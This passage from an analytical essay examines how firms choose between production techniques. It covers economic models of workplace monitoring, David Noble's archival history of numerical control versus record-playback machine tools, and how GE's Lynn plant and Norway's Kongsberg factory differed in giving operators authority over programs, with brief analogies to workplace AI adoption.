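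The example also assumes that N needs as much labour as R. If N needed only half as much, and the other half of the workers found jobs at the going rate, they would produce 15 elsewhere and the two techniques would tie at 80. AI that replaces people can save labour in this way, so critics cannot assume that every profitable AI system only moves money from staff to owners. The example applies best to systems that watch workers, set their pace or make them easier to replace.

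### A model of monitoring

Economists have formal models of the same idea. *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* (Guy and Skott, 2005) credits Marglin and Samuel Bowles, who published a model in 1985, with analysing how firms can adopt inefficient techniques. Guy and Skott's own model is about monitoring. Before the 1980s, a haulage firm usually had only a vague idea of where its trucks were. Satellites now track where a truck is and how its engine is running. Driving takes the same skill as before, but the driver has less chance to use slack in the schedule, and the employer can see where to remove it.

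In the model, a worker chooses an effort level, *e*, to maximise *p*(*e*) × [*w* − *v*(*e*) − *h*]. Here *w* is the wage, *v*(*e*) is the strain of the effort and *h* is what the worker could expect after losing the job. The term *p*(*e*) reflects how long the job is likely to last, which increases with effort because employers dismiss people who slack. Better monitoring ties job security more closely to effort, so a firm gets more work for the same wage.

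In one of their simulations, better monitoring comes with a 25% loss of productivity. Wages fall from 4.91 to 4.12 and workers put in about a third more effort. Profits still rise, from 1.40 to 1.54.

This simulation compares an economy where no firm uses the technique with one where all firms do, so it doesn't establish that a single firm would adopt it. Much of the extra profit comes from the general fall in wages, which leaves workers with worse alternatives. If one firm adopted the technique alone, its workers would still have their old alternatives. Guy and Skott's equations then give the firm a profit of only about 1.11, so it would do better to keep the old technique. If all the other firms had adopted the new technique, a firm that went back to the old one would make about 1.98, so competition would tend to undo the change.

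In the equations, competition can lead firms to adopt a wasteful technique, but only if the waste is limited. With the same improvement in monitoring, a firm acting alone would gain by adopting the technique if productivity fell by less than about 20%. Above that, firms would adopt it only if employers acted together or somebody else paid.

Closer monitoring can raise workers' pay as well as lower it. In *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, Skott and Guy (2007) simulate a large improvement in firms' ability to monitor their low-paid workers. If firms can substitute fairly easily between low-paid and high-paid workers, the low-paid wage rises from 4.45 to 5.73, because firms get more out of each worker and want to hire more. If firms need the two groups in nearly fixed proportions, the low-paid wage falls to 2.55. Skott and Guy think low substitutability is the more realistic case.

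Such models are hard to test on pay data because new technology usually changes workers' skills and power together. Several studies found that people who used computers at work earned more, which seemed to be a reward for skill. DiNardo and Pischke then found that German workers who used pencils at work earned a similar premium.

### What makes refusal affordable

In the two-technique example, choosing R costs the owner 10 in profit, or 5% of the original value of the output. Several things can make this loss affordable, though international rivalry weakens each of them.

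| What loosens the compulsion | How it helps R | How it fails under international rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market power | With few rivals, the price holds and the owner can accept a profit of 50 | A foreign firm using N enters the market and cuts the price |
| Subsidy | A payment of more than 10 makes R the more profitable choice | Other governments subsidise N, so the cost of protecting R rises |
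| Industry-wide agreement | If every firm has to pay 60 in wages, N earns 35 and R earns 50 | Foreign plants stay outside the agreement and take the work |
| Common rules | A ban on N, or a tax on it of more than 10, removes its advantage | Producers elsewhere go on using N and win export markets |
| Small cost difference | Loyal customers, better quality or transport costs make up for the 10 | Foreign rivals reinvest their extra profit and widen the gap |

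Market power and subsidies can help either technique. McCormick could afford his inferior moulding machines for three years, and the US Air Force subsidised the development of numerical control. Even a firm with few competitors may not be free to choose R, because investors who see that N would earn 60 can buy the firm and switch it to N.

An industry-wide agreement works differently because it removes the reward for weakening workers. If every firm has to pay the same wage whichever technique it uses, R is cheaper at any wage because its materials and machines cost 15 less. Similarly, Guy and Skott argue that if unions set how hard people work, firms can still adopt more productive techniques, but they gain nothing from those that are profitable only because they make people work harder.

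Guy and Skott cite a study by Wallerstein of 16 rich countries between 1980 and 1992. Wage inequality changed a lot in only three of them, the United States, Canada and Britain. Guy and Skott reason that if all 16 had access to the same technologies, technical change increased overall inequality only where individual wage bargaining was normal. This suggests that countries trading with one another could keep different arrangements for at least a decade. But three countries are not many, and they differed from the others in more than how they set wages.

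An agreement at home can still leave an industry exposed to foreign competition. Suppose foreign firms using N can sell the same output for 145. At that price, every home firm paying 60 in wages loses 5 with R and would lose 20 with N. A tariff would help, but only in the home market. The workers could also keep R competitive by accepting 50, which would bring its costs down to those of the foreign firms. Foreign competition might then reduce the workers' gains from R without changing the technique.

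Common rules can cover foreign competitors too if they apply where a product is sold or used. A country that requires staff to be able to inspect and reverse an AI system's lending decisions can impose this on foreign banks that lend to its residents, but not on loans those banks make elsewhere. Competition therefore constrains companies more in some industries than in others. A chip maker competes with factories around the world, while a care home competes mostly with others nearby.

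Some of AI's cost advantage comes from rules that, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, burden human labour more heavily than software. A country that taxed the two more equally would remove part of the pressure to replace people without banning AI. But its exporters would still face rivals who paid no such tax.

The cost of human oversight will also differ between industries. A trading firm that had to approve each transaction by hand could lose most of its business, but a bank that checked only its largest loans might lose very little.

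Competition between states is harder to soften, because no authority above them can impose common rules and the loser of a war may not get a second chance. A government might accept a lot of waste for a small military advantage. But much of what states do is less exposed to this pressure. For example, a country can keep human caseworkers in its benefits office without being conquered for it.

How soon a technology brings an advantage also matters. Barnett and colleagues explain why countries worldwide have held back from human cloning by arguing that any competitive advantage would take decades or even centuries to arrive, so they lose little by waiting. By the same reasoning, governments could restrict uses of AI that bring slow or small advantages without much help from other countries. To restrict military uses that bring quick advantages, they would probably need an agreement with inspections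 good enough to detect a violation before the violator gained an advantage from it.

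## Noble's archival history of numerical control

American engineers devised several ways to automate machine tools after the Second World War. Their most important customer, the US Air Force, cared little about price, and many of the manufacturers were fighting their unions. David Noble argued that these circumstances, more than efficiency, determined which method industry adopted. He made the case in an essay, *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979), and at greater length in a book first published in 1984, *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011). He drew on records at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one inventor's private files and interviews with engineers. The Air Force's files on the project did not survive, so he reconstructed its reasons from other people's papers.

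### Three ways to make the same part

A workshop can make a metal disc with an accurate edge on a milling machine, where a spinning cutter removes metal as the table carries the workpiece past it. A machinist working by hand reads the blueprint, decides the order of the cuts, sets the speeds and moves the table with cranks and levers. The machinist stops to measure, and can often hear or feel that a cut is going wrong. Most of this knowledge is never written down.

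Factories already had machines that unskilled workers could run, but a skilled worker had to set each one up for a particular part. Changing the part meant expensive retooling, so these machines were economical only for long runs, and most metalworking was done in small batches. Tracer machines helped with curved shapes. Like a key-copying machine, they had a stylus that followed a template while the cutter reproduced its outline. Someone still had to make the templates, and an experienced machinist had to set up the job and supervise it.

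With record-playback, a machinist makes the first disc by hand, and the machine makes the rest by replaying a tape of its movements. According to Noble, engineers at General Electric (GE) noticed that the recording also captured small adjustments that machinists made without thinking. The engineers could edit out the pauses for measuring. The knowledge still comes from the machinist, but the tape gives the firm a copy of it.

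In numerical control (NC), a part programmer sits at a desk and calculates the cutter's movements from the blueprint, without a machinist having to perform them. If the disc is 3.5 inches across and the cutter half an inch across, the cutter's centre has to follow a circle with a radius of 2 inches, the sum of their radii. MIT's first system moved the cutter only in straight lines, so the programmer had to replace the circle with a polygon. Staying within a thousandth of an inch of the circle takes about 100 sides if the polygon's corners lie on it.

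For each side, the tape specifies how far to move along each axis (direction of movement) and how long the move should take. The control unit converts the distances into electrical pulses, each representing 0.0005 inch of movement. For a cut that goes 0.1 inch one way and 0.05 inch the other, it sends 200 pulses to one motor and 100 to the other over the same period, so the cut is straight. The programmer has to anticipate anything a machinist would have noticed during the cut.

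Record-playback was not designed to benefit machinists. One of the GE managers behind it called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", meaning that lower-paid operators could run copies of their programs. Both methods reduced the need for skilled labour, and the main difference was who wrote the program. Erik Christiansen, who studied automatic machines in Britain for the Trades Union Congress in 1968, found that machinists kept control of the work and their old pay scale only where firms used record-playback or another kind of manual programming. He found only six record-playback machines and doubted that the arrangement would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions off the shop floor.

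### Record-playback at General Electric

About 15,000 members of the United Electrical Workers worked at GE's main plant in Schenectady, New York. They struck over pay in January 1946, with a good deal of local support, and in March the company gave them a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. That November, *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", in which two Canadians, Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, promised devices that would never tire or ask for higher wages. The article inspired Lowell Holmes, a young engineer in GE's Industrial Control Division, who demonstrated a record-playback control with his colleague Lawrence Peaslee in 1947. The control was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as good as the tracer machines on the market. Leaver built a very similar system in Canada the same year.

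In his essay, Noble writes that Gisholt, a Wisconsin machine-tool company, also developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. The book gives a different sequence, in which Gisholt based its system on an invention by Leif Eric de Neergaard, who applied for a patent in 1945 but did not join the company until 1950.

GE could not find customers for record-playback. Noble reports that some potential buyers' objections were technical. If a machinist used a template to make the recording, the tape reproduced any error in the template. The motors that positioned the tool introduced small errors during both recording and playback. The equipment had about 200 electronic tubes, which seemed too many for a machine shop. Buyers also asked why they should make a tape from a template when a tracer machine could use the template directly. GE's engineers had answers, such as using a cheap template once and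 throwing it away, but they were showing an unfinished product. John Diebold of Harvard Business School, an early writer on automation, thought record-playback was a very good solution for small batches.

In the essay, Noble emphasises the demand for managerial control as another reason for the lack of interest. One person who saw a demonstration said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Noble reads this as such a demand, but it could equally be a complaint that the system copied every mistake in the original.

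### How MIT took over Parsons's project

Numerical control began at a company in Michigan that had no union at the time. John Parsons manufactured helicopter rotor blades and had trouble making accurate templates for checking their shape. The usual method was to calculate 17 points along a curve, join them by hand and file the metal down to the line. His engineer Frank Stulen used IBM punched-card machines to calculate 200 points, and a worker then drilled a hole at each point, which left much less filing. The permitted error fell from nine thousandths of an inch to one thousandth. Parsons reasoned that the cards could position the drill directly, which would eliminate both the operator and the operator's mistakes.

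He took the idea to the Air Force, whose new high-speed aircraft needed wing panels and their stiffening ribs cut from a single piece of metal. In June 1949 the Air Force gave him a $200,000 contract to build a machine that would cut such panels automatically. He hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which had developed control systems for guns during the war, to help with the controls.

Parsons wanted a machine that would make a series of straight cuts at calculated depths, leaving a slightly ridged surface for workers to file smooth. The MIT engineers wanted to control three axes continuously and simultaneously, so the machine could carve any shape they could describe mathematically. Noble found their reasons in letters and notebooks. The laboratory's director, Gordon Brown, wrote to an MIT administrator that the job was a "wonderful opportunity to carry forward the basic research" of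 two colleagues. The project also offered a use for Whirlwind, a large digital computer whose director, Jay Forrester, badly needed applications to justify its cost. The work ran over budget, Parsons's company was close to bankruptcy, and MIT applied to the Air Force for a contract of its own. Parsons was out of the project by 1951.

In September 1952 MIT demonstrated its milling machine to 215 people from 130 companies. The inventor Albert Thomas wrote to *Business Week* to ask why the machine needed 250 electronic tubes and 175 relays, when his own system could cut any three-dimensional shape with nine tubes.

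The laboratory then tried to prove that NC saved money. Two young economists, Robert Gregory and Thomas Atwater, compared MIT's costs for a set of parts with estimates from machine shops in New England. George Newton, a senior member of the laboratory, read their findings in 1955. He noted that the "vast majority" of the jobs had cost more with NC, and he worried that readers would conclude it was uneconomic. The final report mentioned the high cost of programming but still called NC "now competitive with conventional manufacturing methods". The shops' estimates varied enormously, and a university's costs on a prototype are a poor guide to what a factory would have paid. The study therefore doesn't establish that NC was more expensive, but it does show that MIT was promoting NC to industry without good evidence that it was cheaper.

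### A market paid for by the Air Force

Programming was the largest expense. Even a simple part could take many hours of hand calculation, and a complex one could take weeks. In 1956 Douglas Ross and his colleagues at MIT developed a programming language, APT (Automatically Programmed Tools). The programmer described the part and the cuts in a restricted, English-like vocabulary, and a computer calculated the path of the tool. Instead of a separate routine for each kind of surface, as in earlier programs, APT had one general method for moving a cutter through space, which programmers adapted to each job.

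This generality suited the Air Force, which wanted a single language that could handle five axes and let it send machining programs from one plant to another in an emergency. Nineteen aircraft firms worked on APT under MIT's coordination, with Air Force money. But APT needed the largest computers available, and its first programmers were all professional mathematicians. Ross admitted that it stayed "erratic and unreliable" for a long time. Noble says that some aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited them better, and that senior managers overruled their staff because APT helped with military business. Much of that business was on cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a firm's costs and adds a fee.

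Few companies would buy NC with their own money. By 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, had invested in it. In 1955 supporters of NC persuaded the Air Force to change the specifications for its stockpile of machine tools from tracer control to NC. The Air Force agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 NC machines in its contractors' factories, and it paid the contractors to learn to use them. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million on NC between 1949 and 1959.

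Research spending by machine-tool builders rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957, which Noble links to this new market. The Air Force's decision to buy came four years into that period, so it cannot explain all of the increase. Some builders may have expected the decision, though, and others already had development contracts.

### Why numerical control prevailed

State demand explains more of the outcome than anything else. The Air Force wanted machines with four or five axes, which could tilt the cutter or rotate the table while also moving in three directions. Record-playback could capture only what a machinist was able to do, and Noble concedes that cutting complex parts in this way was "simply beyond the capacity" of both record-playback and manual methods.

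In the book, Noble estimates that machinists could do over 90% of metalworking, so record-playback could in principle have served most shops. But the Air Force, which had the money, wanted parts they couldn't make. Noble adds that the Air Force's requirements were themselves partly a matter of choice. It preferred heavily equipped aircraft with small engines, so it had to save weight in the structure, which required difficult machining. The Soviet air force chose lighter equipment and larger engines. Noble doesn't compare how well the two kinds of aircraft performed, so the example doesn't show that the Americans could have copied the Soviets without loss.

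The engineers' preferences explain why the system was so elaborate. Parsons's simpler machine might have cut the wing panels, and several inventors had cheaper designs. In 1950 the Arma Corporation, a maker of gunfire controls, demonstrated a lathe that ran from a roll of punched brown paper. It reportedly took four minutes to make a part that took a skilled machinist thirty. Arma received hundreds of inquiries but no orders.

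Noble goes further and argues that engineers' attempts to eliminate "human error" expressed employers' distrust of labour. The evidence for this is thin. The MIT engineers themselves cited research, money and the attraction of a hard problem, and people who had spent the war automating guns had plenty of reason to think about human error without having workers in mind.

NC seemed likely to save money on templates, the special fixtures that hold a part in position, and the wages of machinists and toolmakers. Noble accepts that record-playback seemed to offer smaller savings on all of these. But NC also required spending on machines, computers and programmers, and companies did not think the savings were large enough to justify investing without help.

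Noble's best evidence that managers wanted control comes from people who sold or assessed the equipment. A GE consulting engineer who had worked on both projects told him that with NC there was no need to "get your hands dirty, or argue". Another GE engineer, who acted as an intermediary between research and sales, said that record-playback left control of speeds and output with the machinist, while NC gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" These men knew the customers well, but they were talking to a historian decades later, and their view of why customers bought the equipment is weaker evidence than the customers' own records would be.

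Noble found better evidence in the history of the Specialmatic, a control that F. P. Caruthers designed in the late 1950s. Operators programmed it at the machine by inserting steel keys in the right order and setting the speeds with dials. This gave them automatic operation without a tape from the office or the copying errors of record-playback. L. A. Leifer, an engineer at Gisholt, evaluated the Specialmatic for possible adoption by his firm. He listed among its "unfavorable features" that it left operators to decide the sequence, speeds and feeds, and so did not help management control production closely. He also thought that tape control would save setup time, but he treated management control as a separate advantage. The Specialmatic sold a little and then disappeared, partly because its makers lacked the capital to promote it. Caruthers had urged an official of the United Auto Workers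 to demand it at a trade show in 1960, but the union did not take it up.

The strikes are less useful as evidence. Noble lists major stoppages at Boeing, Bell Aircraft, Republic and other companies that used automatic machine tools, but he does not show that the plants with the most trouble adopted NC sooner or more fully. At the design stage, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from his argument. GE, which had bitter disputes with its workers, produced record-playback, the system that relied on machinists, while NC came from a firm without a union and a university laboratory. GE later sold NC too, and its popular magnetic-tape control could still do record-playback, but the company soon stopped mentioning this in its manuals. Hardware cost cannot be the reason, since customers would have got the feature anyway, but GE may have concluded that nobody wanted it.

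Secrecy is also weak evidence of motive. Holmes told Noble, "We didn't go tell the union about the project," but he also said that the system never left the laboratory, so the question of how workers would react never arose. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who was a publicist at GE and based *Player Piano* partly on the record-playback lathe, remembered that the company wanted no publicity. Noble writes in the essay that Parsons too kept his plans from the United Auto Workers in his plant, but according to the book, the union organised that plant only in 1950, by which time Parsons had demonstrated his method, appeared in *Business Week* and won his Air Force contract.

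### Reviewers and participants

Historians mostly admired the book, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*. But David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor, wrote in a 1985 review in *Science* that the "dogmatism" of Noble's approach harmed the thesis. He also pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted.

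Noble's own evidence supports Brody on the second point. If managers had valued control over machinists as highly as Noble suggests, more of them should have been willing to pay for it, but most waited until the Air Force paid. They may have wanted control and still balked at an expensive, unproven machine, but then their desire for control was not enough to bring NC into their factories. The military had its own reasons for wanting command over production, such as uniform quality and the ability to move work between plants. Its desire for command therefore doesn't show that the Air Force and the aircraft companies shared a plan against skilled workers.

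According to the obituary, the historian of technology Merritt Roe Smith praised Noble's "prodigious research effort" in *Reviews in American History* but criticised a "troubling inattention to basic chronology". Smith also thought Noble disregarded economic explanations of innovation in favour of social and political ones.

The discrepancies over Gisholt and Parsons's union suggest that the complaint about chronology was fair, at least for the essay. The dates matter because Noble argues that conflict influenced the choice of machine, and a union that arrived after the invention cannot have prompted it.

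Smith's complaint about economics is harder to settle. Noble considers the objection that managers want control only because it raises profit. He answers that treating control as just another cost saving hides the difference between a machine that raises output per hour and one that raises profit by overcoming workers' resistance. The distinction is sound, but we can't judge how much of NC's appeal came from each without the calculations firms made when they bought the machines. Noble says that firms rarely checked afterwards whether their justifications had been right. The Air Force may also have made a reasonable bet that programming and computers would become cheaper.

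Much of Noble's account of the takeover depends on Parsons, who believed that MIT had cheated him. Noble had his own quarrel with MIT, which denied him tenure, but the MIT participants confirm important parts of the story. William Pease, who led the project, told Noble that he and his colleagues "were young and expansive in our outlook" and soon saw the idea as much larger than the one Parsons had described. In his notebook for December 1949, Forrester objected that they had not told Parsons or the Air Force how big the job had become. Noble also quotes Frank Reintjes, a senior figure at the laboratory who later wrote his own history, *Numerical control* (Reintjes, 1991), as saying that academics should have stopped once they had shown the machine would work. Reintjes thought they carried on to turn the concept into something industry could use, while Noble stresses the laboratory's need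 for funds and some engineers' business interests. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires that MIT set out to weaken machinists.

### What a subsidised choice leaves open

Noble makes a strong case against the view that NC won out in the 1950s because engineering tests and market competition showed it to be the most efficient option. Workable alternatives existed, nobody compared them properly with NC, and the government paid for NC's development.

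The Air Force subsidy that strengthens Noble's case also makes it hard to judge whether a single firm could have refused NC and survived. A contractor could accept an expensive machine because the Air Force bought it, maintained it and paid for the training. Machine-tool builders competed to meet the Air Force's specifications and had little reason to lower their prices. No shop had to find out whether it could use record-playback and still match the prices of rivals using NC. A fair test would need firms that paid for their own equipment, sold similar parts in the same market and could buy either system. That comparison is missing because GE never properly marketed record-playback. It might have shown that NC was a waste of money for most small batches, or that firms using NC would eventually have driven the others out.

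The contractors were under compulsion from their customer, the Air Force. Companies that wanted certain military work had to use APT, and those that could not afford the computers and training lost the contracts. The Air Force could have used the same power to ask for programming on the shop floor for its simpler parts. Every contractor would then have had to provide it, and none could have undercut the rest by refusing. The Air Force did not have that option for five-axis parts, at least given the aircraft it had chosen to build.

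Later buyers were more exposed to competition. In The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the NC business, objected that most users were small job shops, which make parts to order. He said they had adopted NC because it was practical for batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts, too many for hand work and too few for a dedicated machine. He cited a trade association's estimate that job shops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of NC equipment. They also had 60% of all machine tools, so smaller plants had a proportionate share of NC equipment.

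Fallows agreed that the price had been falling and that smaller shops were entering the market. This suggests that by the 1980s many firms found NC worth buying without the Air Force's help, and that a shop that refused it may have been at a disadvantage. It is weak evidence about the 1950s, when the machines were far more expensive and less capable. It also doesn't show that these shops had to take programming away from their machinists. Kuttner said he had never seen the change to NC succeed unless an experienced machinist was in charge of it, including planning the cuts. He accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from machining, but thought they were atypical.

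## The same machines under different workplace arrangements

A factory that bought numerical control still had to decide who could change a program once it reached the machine. Kuttner thought that small shops let machinists do this and that aerospace firms did not. If firms with similar machines gave this authority to different people, managers could still choose how to run the work after the Air Force had settled which technology to develop. Similarly, a firm that has little choice but to adopt an AI system may still be able to decide how far its staff can correct it.

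Much of the evidence comes from Noble, who traced two decades of conflict at General Electric's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. He compared the plant with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which he visited in 1978.

### What operators did on the shop floor

In theory, an NC operator loaded the machine, pressed a button and unloaded the finished part. GE's managers at Lynn believed this and put NC lathe operators two pay grades below the operators of conventional lathes, who often made the same parts. They told the union that an operator could do nothing once the machine had started. The union answered that operators could tell when the cutter was removing too much or too little metal, and could stop the machine.

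Experience supported the union. Castings vary, cutters wear down, and metal that is flat while clamped may curve when released. Roger Tulin, an NC operator whom Noble quotes in his essay, explained that a cutter worn too slightly to notice could leave a critical slot half a thousandth of an inch too small. Programs also contained mistakes, especially the first time a shop ran them.

After a 28-day strike in early 1965, GE gave NC operators the same grade as the others. During the dispute, a researcher for their national union had asked other unions how they had fared, and learned that pay for NC work had stayed level in some workplaces and fallen in others. He thought this depended on each local union's bargaining strength, and found no pattern that came from the machines. He worked for a union, but his finding was not encouraging for unions, since he had found no workplace where pay had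 risen.

Operators needed the override dials, which changed how fast the machine cut, to make good parts. But the dials also let them limit output. In many shops, Noble found the dials set to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate, which people in some places called the "70 percent syndrome". Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent of the rate they wanted, so that an operator who turned the dial to 70 percent would still work at 91 percent of the rate they wanted. Other managers locked the dials, but then had trouble getting usable parts. At Lynn, an engineer drew up a plan to lock the dials, but GE never carried it out.

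GE judged the machines by "tape time", the share of working time in which the tape controlled the machine, and aimed for 80 percent. This counted against operators who stopped the tape to correct a cut. Operators could also easily inflate the figure by running slow rough-cutting cycles on finishing work, which could stretch a twenty-minute job to an hour and a half. When supervisors pressed harder, some operators said, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers." They stopped cleaning lint out of the tape reader or stepping in to prevent crashes, and the scrap rate rose sharply.

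One large aerospace plant took away operators' authority to edit programs but still relied on their judgement to correct the programs' errors. A machinist there told Noble that once the Air Force had approved a tape for production, changing a single movement meant a new inspection and a lot of paperwork. Operators instead moved the machine by hand or wedged thin pieces of material under the part, although the rules forbade them to alter the fixtures.

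It is hard to know how long this reliance would have lasted. Noble could not say how much of the intervention was due to unreliable equipment, which manufacturers might improve, and how much to the nature of metal cutting.

### Lynn without foremen

By 1968 GE had spent more than $5 million on 52 NC machines at Lynn and planned to double the number. The area with the most sophisticated equipment had the highest scrap rate and lowest productivity in the plant. A group of managers studied the problem and, unusually for Lynn, blamed the way management had designed the jobs. They wrote that operators felt GE treated them as "immature, irresponsible, incompetent people".

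They responded with the Pilot Program, which began that autumn with 21 operators on seven lathes. The participants, known as pilots, worked without foremen or punch clocks, chose their own lunch breaks and received a 10 percent bonus. GE was about to abolish piecework for some 120 well-paid employees elsewhere in the plant, and managers also hoped that the prospect of new, higher rates would soften the union's opposition.

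GE did not specify what the pilots would do, and its negotiators said they wanted to find out. The pilots worked with programmers to correct tapes, fixed mistakes in planning documents and organised their own supply of gauges. From June 1970 they also scheduled production and could reject poor parts from an earlier stage of machining. Noble reports that output and machine use then rose, while losses from bad parts fell. In 1971 GE extended the arrangement to all 60 or so of the NC lathe operators.

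The pilots gained less control over programming than over scheduling. In his essay, Noble says they received some training in programming. According to the book, they asked for a full course, but GE taught them only the basics of NC and nothing about writing or editing programs.

### Two explanations for its end

When managers and the union reviewed the experiment in July 1972, the managers, still relying on tape time, said they saw no improvement in machine use, labour costs or quality. The union objected that tape time did not account for poor scheduling, unfamiliar parts or short runs, but it had no figures of its own.

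Nobody had recorded conditions properly at the start, so neither side could prove its case. R. D. Grimes, a General Motors vice-president who had visited in June, reported less scrap and no grievances. He added that GE's managers knew costs had improved but could not demonstrate it, partly because the products had changed so much. The union cited the program manager's estimate that the program had saved GE $190,000 net. In 1974 another manager put its cost at $800,000 a year and called the benefits slight.

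GE also said the union's demands would make the experiment too expensive. Workers on conventional machines wanted to join, which would have meant paying them the bonus too. A union official who had been a steward in the program gave Noble a different explanation: the company was losing control over its workforce.

GE's own statements lend some support to both accounts. A manager at headquarters questioned the wisdom of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees" and asked whether GE was paying too much. The managers at Lynn told the union that the area was difficult to manage and that the bonus threatened the company's pay structure. Union branches at GE plants in several other states had begun to take an interest.

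In spring 1974 GE agreed to a "trial continuation" that brought back fixed lunch breaks and foremen. Performance deteriorated, and managers took this as evidence that the pilots could not manage themselves. The company ended the program in April 1975 and phased out the bonuses by 1979.

Noble concludes that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to preserve its power. The records support a weaker claim, that managers cared about their authority and ended the experiment without good evidence that it was losing money. But GE had to consider wages at all its plants. If the bonus had spread to other plants, ending the program could have been the profitable decision even if the program paid for itself at Lynn. The decline during the trial continuation does not settle the matter, because the pilots were angry about the new rules and had good reason to expect the program to end.

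A General Foods dog-food factory in Topeka is a better example for Noble's purpose, because it offers a measured saving to weigh against the wish for control. Teams there took over many decisions from managers, and according to the researcher Seymour Melman, unit costs fell by 5 percent and the company saved $1 million a year. General Foods ended the arrangement anyway. *Business Week* reported that managers, engineers and personnel staff had felt threatened because the workers "performed almost too well".

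### Editing programs at Lynn and Kongsberg

During the 1970s, manufacturers began to build small computers into machine-tool controls, a design called computer numerical control (CNC). The machine stored the program, so a person standing beside it could correct a mistake without sending for a new tape.

At Lynn, GE allowed only supervisors and programmers to make such corrections, and often kept the controls locked. Managers feared losing control of the shop floor and upsetting the system of pay grades. Programmers said that operators lacked the training. If a program failed after the programmers had gone home for the night, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

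The buyer decided whether to lock the machine's control. The supplier General Numeric advertised its control to small shops as a way for operators to edit programs on the floor. It told large firms that the same control could prevent an operator from "tampering with the part program".

The Kongsberg factory was about the same size as Lynn and also made aircraft parts and turbines for commercial and military customers. It had the same types of CNC machines, though mostly from European manufacturers. All its operators were trained in programming. They routinely changed the order of cuts and added or removed operations, and they sometimes rebuilt a whole program, for safety and convenience as well as efficiency. When an operator was satisfied, the machine produced a corrected tape, which a programmer checked before it went into the factory's library.

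Programmers still wrote most of the programs for complex aircraft parts. Noble asked one of them, who had learned programming while working as an operator, whether he minded people altering his work. He replied that "the operator knows best", since the operator had to make the part and knew the particular machine.

### Norway's data agreements

Noble attributes the difference largely to the union. In 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union hired the Norwegian Computing Center, a government-run institute, to study computer systems for production and planning. Joint projects with employers were already well known, but Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe this study as the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without them. By commissioning the work alone, the union could decide which questions the researchers asked.

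The researchers and shop stewards produced textbooks on the new technology. Unions also negotiated "data agreements" with individual companies and with the employers' federation, which gave the unions a say in decisions about new systems. At Kongsberg, the workers had a "data shop steward", a former assembly worker who examined each system management proposed. He looked for features that could measure an individual's performance or monitor the shop floor, and according to Noble, every new system had some. The union assigned another member to supervise the steward, in case he became too attached to the technology or to management's point of view.

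By November 1980, data agreements covered 90 percent of Norwegian workplaces, according to a New Zealand newspaper report headlined *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist and researcher on the union's project, told a seminar in Christchurch that their main provisions were rights to information, retraining and participation in developing systems.

Norwegian employees also had more general rights. Under the Basic Agreement between LO and N.A.F. (1982), the main confederations of unions and employers, any firm with at least 100 employees had to have a works council, a joint body of managers and elected employees. Managers had to bring changes in production methods to the council early enough for its opinion to influence their decision. But they only had to consider that opinion and report back, and these rules did not give operators the right to edit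 programs.

The agreements therefore cannot fully explain what happened at Kongsberg. Noble considered the factory unusual even for Norway, and if nearly every workplace had a data agreement, something else must have made this one different. He mentions its exceptionally strong union branch in a close-knit working-class town, its importance to the state and its involvement in the union's research project from the beginning. Local conditions may still matter a great deal. The Basic Agreement between LO and NHO (1998) still listed a supplementary agreement on computer systems, yet Fafo (2026), a Norwegian research institute, expects the results of workplace reorganisation to depend largely on how well unions and employers cooperate locally.

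### What unlike plants cannot prove

Comparing the two factories shows that a firm could use CNC without keeping operators away from the programs. It doesn't show which of the many differences between the factories explains why Kongsberg's operators could edit them. Kongsberg had a different owner and legal system, a stronger union and better-trained operators, and any of these might have led managers to permit editing. So adopting Norway's data agreements in Massachusetts might have changed very little at Lynn.

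The two cases also don't show how the choice affected output or costs. Noble argues that locking the controls at Lynn led to poorer parts and more idle time, but he gives no comparable figures for output, scrap or cost at Kongsberg. Kongsberg was also state-owned, so it could have survived with higher costs than a private competitor.

Comparing Lynn with itself avoids some of these problems, since the owner, town and union stayed the same. But the operators in the pilot program were volunteers and received extra pay. Noble notes that the program drew some of the best machinists away from other areas, so part of any improvement may have come from who took part. A 101-day strike and a succession of new parts also interrupted the experiment. To isolate the effect of self-management, GE would have needed reliable records from before the program and a similar group of operators who did the same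 work and got the extra pay but kept their foreman.

Few firms collected evidence of this quality. The economist Barry Wilkinson, whose British case studies Noble cites, found no firm that could show its new technology had met the expectations used to justify buying it. Managers would say that a machine had paid for itself in about two years, but they had no precise measurements. So they often chose who would control the machines without knowing which arrangement was cheaper. Competition might still have favoured the cheaper arrangement in the long run, as firms that chose badly lost business, but it could not have determined each decision.

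### Small shops under competition

Lynn and Kongsberg both did military work, which may have sheltered them from price competition. Small job shops had less protection, so their practices are more relevant to whether a firm can survive while leaving authority with workers.

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Kuttner wrote that 90 percent of companies in the tool and die business had fewer than fifty employees, and more than half had fewer than ten. He argued that NC gave their machinists better tools without shifting the balance of power. A machinist who planned how to remove the metal before cutting it had gone "from bee to architect", he wrote, which was "the opposite of deskilling". He was alluding to Marx's remark that an architect, unlike a bee, builds in the imagination first.

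Kuttner also quoted a job shop operator who liked to give NC equipment to an average worker, so that the others would want to prove they could use it too. Kuttner admitted that readers could see this as a plot to divide the workforce, but he thought power had not shifted, because the same man still controlled the process.

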